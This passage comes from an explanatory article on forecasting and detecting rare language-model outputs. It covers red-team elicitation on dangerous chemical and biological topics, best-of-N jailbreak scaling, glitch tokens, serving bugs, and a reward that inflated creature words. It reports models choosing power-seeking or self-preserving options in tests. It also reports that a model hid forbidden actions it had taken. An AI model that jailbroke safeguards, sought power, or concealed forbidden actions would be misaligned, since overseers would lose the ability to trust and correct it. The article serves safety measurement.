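The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for two Claude models and their base models. They tested forecasts of the highest elicitation probability on up to 90,000 prompts, and forecasts of the chance of at least one occurrence on up to 500,000, drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. In most tests the behaviour was one exact sentence, or a keyword within it, because a single run of the model is enough to compute the probability of that text. The table shows the typical factor by which these forecasts missed, alongside the same figure for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

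| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Bell-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence in *n* answers | 19 | 330 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by a factor of far more than 47. The forecasts overall were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Using more test prompts reduced the typical error, which fell to a factor of about 22 with 1,000 prompts.

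A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the assumption that it would stay the same as in the test set. Small errors were easier to achieve here because these probabilities were much larger than those of exact sentences, and a probability near 1 has little room to grow. A keyword is also only a rough sign that an answer is useful.

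The method also worked on non-hostile prompts. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it would do with real tools.

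#### The assumptions behind a forecast

The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption when they learn which prompts work and adapt. The fit also depends on just ten prompts, so a slightly different test set can change the forecast considerably.

The choice of the Gumbel family has weaker support than the general theorem. The paper justifies it partly by analogy with how a model's average loss on held-out text falls with more training, and leaves testing the other two families to later work. Under the fitted law, the highest elicitation probability always approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows, so the forecast would eventually be much too high if no prompt in the distribution could push the probability above, say, one in 1,000. In plots from the sampled-answer experiment, many but not all of the highest probabilities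 followed the expected line.

Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates of the probability of any harmful answer instead of the exact sentences. They used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, a random split probably puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

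### Power laws over repeated attempts

A power law can also appear when someone repeatedly retries a fixed set of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes an earlier study, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024), in which the share of requests that succeeded at least once grew predictably with the number of attempts.

For a single request this cannot be a power law if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. A power law in the average over requests must come from the spread of *p* between them. If the density of elicitation probabilities near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for some positive *b*, the average chance that all attempts fail is

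$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\, dp \;\propto\; k^{-b}$$

for large *k*. Easy requests succeed early, and those that remain are increasingly the ones with tiny probabilities.

With *b* = 1/2, for example, 10% of requests could have a probability below 0.01 and 1% a probability below 0.0001. About 9% of requests would be unanswered after 100 attempts, and about 0.9% after 10,000. If every request instead had a probability of 0.05, only 0.6% would remain after 100 attempts and practically none after 1,000.

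Extrapolating such a curve assumes that the spread keeps the same shape at probabilities too small to measure. If a tenth of the requests had a probability of one in a trillion, the curve would level off at 10% for any realistic number of attempts. The extreme-value forecasts depend instead on the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so success with one kind of extrapolation does not support the other.

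### Rare events in models seen only from outside

In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues published RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's answers. It first defines a distribution of prompts, using a fixed mapping that turns 200 random numbers into 40 tokens. The mapping relies on the token vectors of a small open model, called the surrogate. The prompts are not meant to resemble what people type.

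RareTrap then splits one small probability into a product of larger ones. It runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe answers. Random walks from those prompts generate 900 more prompts whose answers are at least as severe as the least severe answer kept. The method selects the most severe 10% of this new set and repeats the process until enough answers reach the target severity. In a test of Qwen3-14B for extreme repetition, this took three selection steps, and 41% of the last set reached the target. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.00041, from 3,700 runs. The same number of direct samples would contain only one or two such answers.

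Eshra and colleagues applied the method to repetition and to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power. With one common surrogate, the estimated probability of such a long answer ranged from 0.0013 to 1 across ten open models. It was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at their high reasoning settings. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, leaving no visible text.

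The paper's headline figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only where at least a tenth of the prompts triggered the behaviour. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, and in those tests RareTrap stops after ordinary direct sampling. The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated probability of a very long answer was 0.545 with one surrogate and 0.0093 with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as rates to expect in use.

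In each of four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover, and warn that they have not validated much smaller estimates. They add that ties, such as many answers of the same length, can bias the result.

A graded measure such as length lets RareTrap approach the target in steps. Harmful answers could be harder to find this way, because a model may comply fully with one prompt and refuse every prompt near it. The early steps would then not show where to search, and the method could miss the prompt, much as a poor proposal misses "Okay".

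### What direct sampling can check

Estimating an output's probability with a typical error of about 30% requires seeing the output roughly ten times. Checking a probability of one in 10,000 by direct sampling therefore takes about 100,000 samples, and checking one in a billion takes about 10 billion. Wu and Hilton could check probabilities close to one in a billion because their models had at most four layers and produced a single token per prompt. Even so, their rarest tokens appeared only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. For full answers from models with billions of parameters, Angell and colleagues checked probabilities only down to about one in 10,000.

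Estimates that agree with direct sampling may still be wrong for outputs too rare to sample. Requests that gave no harmful answer in 10,000 samples are the ones the model refuses most reliably, and an altered model may represent the target least accurately on those requests. Similarly, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests extending its forecasts to billions of prompts, but its largest check used 500,000, drawn from only 100,000 different ones.

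Direct sampling can still expose an estimate that is much too low. If an estimator puts the probability of a harmful answer at one in a billion, but one appears in a million direct samples, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of seeing one would be only 0.1% if it were right. A million harmless answers would not confirm the estimate, because they only put the probability below about three in a million.

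## Rare outputs reported from released models

A model in wide use produces far more answers than any test can sample. If it gives a billion answers a day, an output with a probability of one in a million appears about 1,000 times a day. Users notice some of these outputs, and developers have traced a few to a cause. The cause can be the training loss, but it can also be a vocabulary poorly matched to the training data, a reward signal or the software that runs the finished model.

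### Tokens that hardly occur in training

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary with a separate program, using a smaller collection of text than the model trains on. Some strings are common enough in that collection to get their own token but hardly ever occur in the model's training text. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens, and the best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". A prompt that contains one can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text.

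In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found such tokens by inspecting the model's weights. Training only pushes down the probability of a token that never occurs, as described earlier, so the output columns of these tokens drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the columns of tokens they knew to be unused, such as placeholders, and ranked every other token by how closely its column pointed in the same direction. For models with a separate input matrix, they used the length of each token's input vector instead. The input vector of an absent token gets no gradient, so it either keeps its small starting value or shrinks towards zero through weight decay, which reduces weights slightly at each step.

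They then prompted each model to repeat the 2% of its vocabulary ranked most suspicious, using prompts that give ordinary tokens a high probability. A token counted as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% under every prompt. On OLMo v1.7, they could compare the rankings with the training text, and the rankings closely followed how often each token occurred. Testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, only slightly more than testing the top 2%.

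| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

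Land and Bartolo usually confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. Pythia and OLMo use essentially the same vocabulary, built from Pythia's training text. OLMo trained on different text and has almost 13 times as many confirmed tokens. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's vocabulary and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. Land and Bartolo tested at most 2% of each vocabulary, so the counts cannot exceed that. For Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so the true total may be higher.

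As the gradient calculation predicts, the loss in these models made tokens that were almost never the right answer very unlikely. This is a fault only when such a token is the right answer, for instance when a user asks the model to repeat it. The start-of-text marker in a model called Jamba is an extreme case. It clearly occurred in training, but its highest probability as an output was about one in 100 million, presumably because the model reads the marker but never has to predict it.

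A second source of the strange answers is the token's input vector, which has had little training and so gives the later layers little information about the text. The model may then respond as if the prompt contained something else, and its response can consist entirely of common words.

### Whether newer models still have them

New vocabularies have replaced old problem tokens with new ones. Land and Bartolo report that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o could not handle many of the tokens the two researchers had found in open models with the same vocabulary. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary, which includes phrases from Chinese advertisements. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that the vocabulary of later OpenAI models also contains such tokens, and that GPT-4o cannot explain some of them.

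GPT-5 also uses this vocabulary. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it output a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model seems to have learned something about the word's meaning but not how to reproduce it. Finke also examined the weights of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI with the same vocabulary. About 936 tokens had very short vectors, but these were mostly reserved tokens and unusual bytes. Many of the odd Chinese and Abkhaz tokens had unusually long vectors, so a search for short ones would have missed them. One reader objected that vector length depends on many things, so it cannot show by itself whether a token occurred in training.

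In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, including versions of Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. They asked each model to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in its vocabulary, and classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary met this definition. These figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because a model can miscount the letters of a well-trained token. Even the repetition task alone flagged 11,733 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. But the criteria differed. Tang and colleagues included fragments of characters and flagged any token that the model did not copy exactly under greedy decoding, while Land and Bartolo excluded such fragments and confirmed a token only if its probability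 was below 1%. Glitch tokens still occur, but the two counts do not show whether they have become more or less common.

Tang and colleagues also repaired many of the failures without changing the model, by replacing each failing token with other tokens that spell the same text. With the best replacement they found by search, models passed all three tasks for 85% of the failing tokens, so those failures came from the token rather than the text it stands for. Undoing only the tokenizer's last step in assembling each token repaired about 40% in the three models where they tried it.

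### Serving faults

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced Thai and Chinese characters in some of the Claude models' English answers to a server misconfiguration. Engineers deployed it on 25 August 2025 to servers that use TPUs, a type of chip made by Google. A change meant to speed up the computation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so the errors look like tokens from the tail of the model's distribution. It could put a Thai greeting into an English answer or an obvious syntax error into code. Some users may have seen such answers in August and September.

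The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the configuration change. Claude models on other companies' platforms did not have the problem. Their being unaffected, and the reversal being enough to end the fault, are strong evidence that the cause was not in the weights. A small numerical error can make a rare token likely. Adding 13.8 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million makes it as likely as all the other tokens together.

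A separate fault affected how tokens were chosen after the model had computed their probabilities. Claude uses top-p sampling, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the servers used an approximate method that was supposed to be inexact only for the least likely tokens. Under some conditions, a compiler bug made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most likely token.

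Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.999 and all the others share 0.001. With a threshold of 0.99, top-p normally allows only the right token. If a fault drops that token and the sampler rescales the rest to add up to 1, every other token becomes 1,000 times as likely, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Nonsense tokens with a total probability of one in 10,000 now have a 10% chance of being chosen at that step. Top-p offers little protection, because it now keeps 99% of what used to be the tail. In general, losing a top token with probability *p* multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/(1 − *p*), so the fault does the most damage when *p* is close to 1.

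Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The company's tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers after an isolated mistake. Anthropic reports that a third fault, which sent requests to the wrong servers, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. It gives no such rate for the two faults that changed which tokens users saw.

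### A reward that favoured goblins

Training can also make an odd word more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages measure growth, not the share of answers that contained the words.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response there as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

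When the KL penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can become a large difference in probability. OpenAI does not say how strong its penalty was.

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the words also became more frequent without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data, which can make the words even more frequent. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

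OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction against the words to Codex, its coding tool. The comparison of rewards on the same task makes this account fairly convincing. Retraining a model without the reward would test it more directly, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

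### Rates from real and simulated use

Developers have begun to measure how often chosen kinds of misbehaviour occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method in which an unreleased model continues the beginnings of recent conversations by writing the next response. The developer uses a detector to estimate how common each kind of misbehaviour is in these responses, then runs the same detector on real conversations after release to check the prediction. This method mostly measures rates on typical prompts, while the extreme-value forecasts described earlier extrapolate to the worst ones.

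OpenAI reports analysing about 1.3 million conversations across models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. It used only conversations from people who allow this use of their data, removed identifying details, and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, such as lying about tools. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.6, includes forecasts from simulated ChatGPT conversations and simulated use inside the company.

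In a related test reported on its alignment blog, OpenAI had five models each write a new final response to roughly 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. GPT-5 Thinking judged the responses in 19 categories, and the company compared the results with rates from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. The lowest nonzero rate this test can register is one case in 100,000, or 0.001%. A single case is weak evidence, because at 95% confidence it is consistent with any true rate between about one in 4 million and one in 18,000.

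A test of this size would usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses. Finding the behaviour in real traffic is also hard. A billion responses a day would include about 1,000 cases, but a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged responses would show the behaviour.

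Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that, in less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then hid what they had done. That is fewer than 10 cases in a million interactions, or fewer than 1,000 in 100 million, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the number of interactions examined. The measured rate would be too low if the model also hid some of these actions from the detector. The rate may not apply to the version that customers received. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview also describes rare cases of active obfuscation by previous versions.

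Such counts cover only behaviours that someone has thought to look for. OpenAI's first check included "goblin" because a safety researcher had seen the word a few times and asked colleagues to add it. Thai letters in an English answer are just as easy to notice, but an equally improbable English word might be mistaken for poor wording.

### Finding the cause from outside

In July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5 gave strange replies to short messages that ended in a dash. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that "see the below" followed by a dash produced text that looked at first like another user's prompt. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes 649 trials with similar punctuation. Hruss suggests that the model acts like a base model and continues a message that seems unfinished. A user quoted on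 the blog had proposed nearly the same explanation.

Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's report as an example of glitch tokens in current models. But the message consists of common words and punctuation, so an under-trained token is an unlikely cause. Instruction tuning may not have fully removed the model's pretrained tendency to continue text. The software might also fail to mark clearly where the user's message ends. Anthropic could distinguish these two explanations by inspecting the exact tokens the model received and running them through earlier versions. Outsiders see only the message and the reply, and the reply would be much the same under either explanation.
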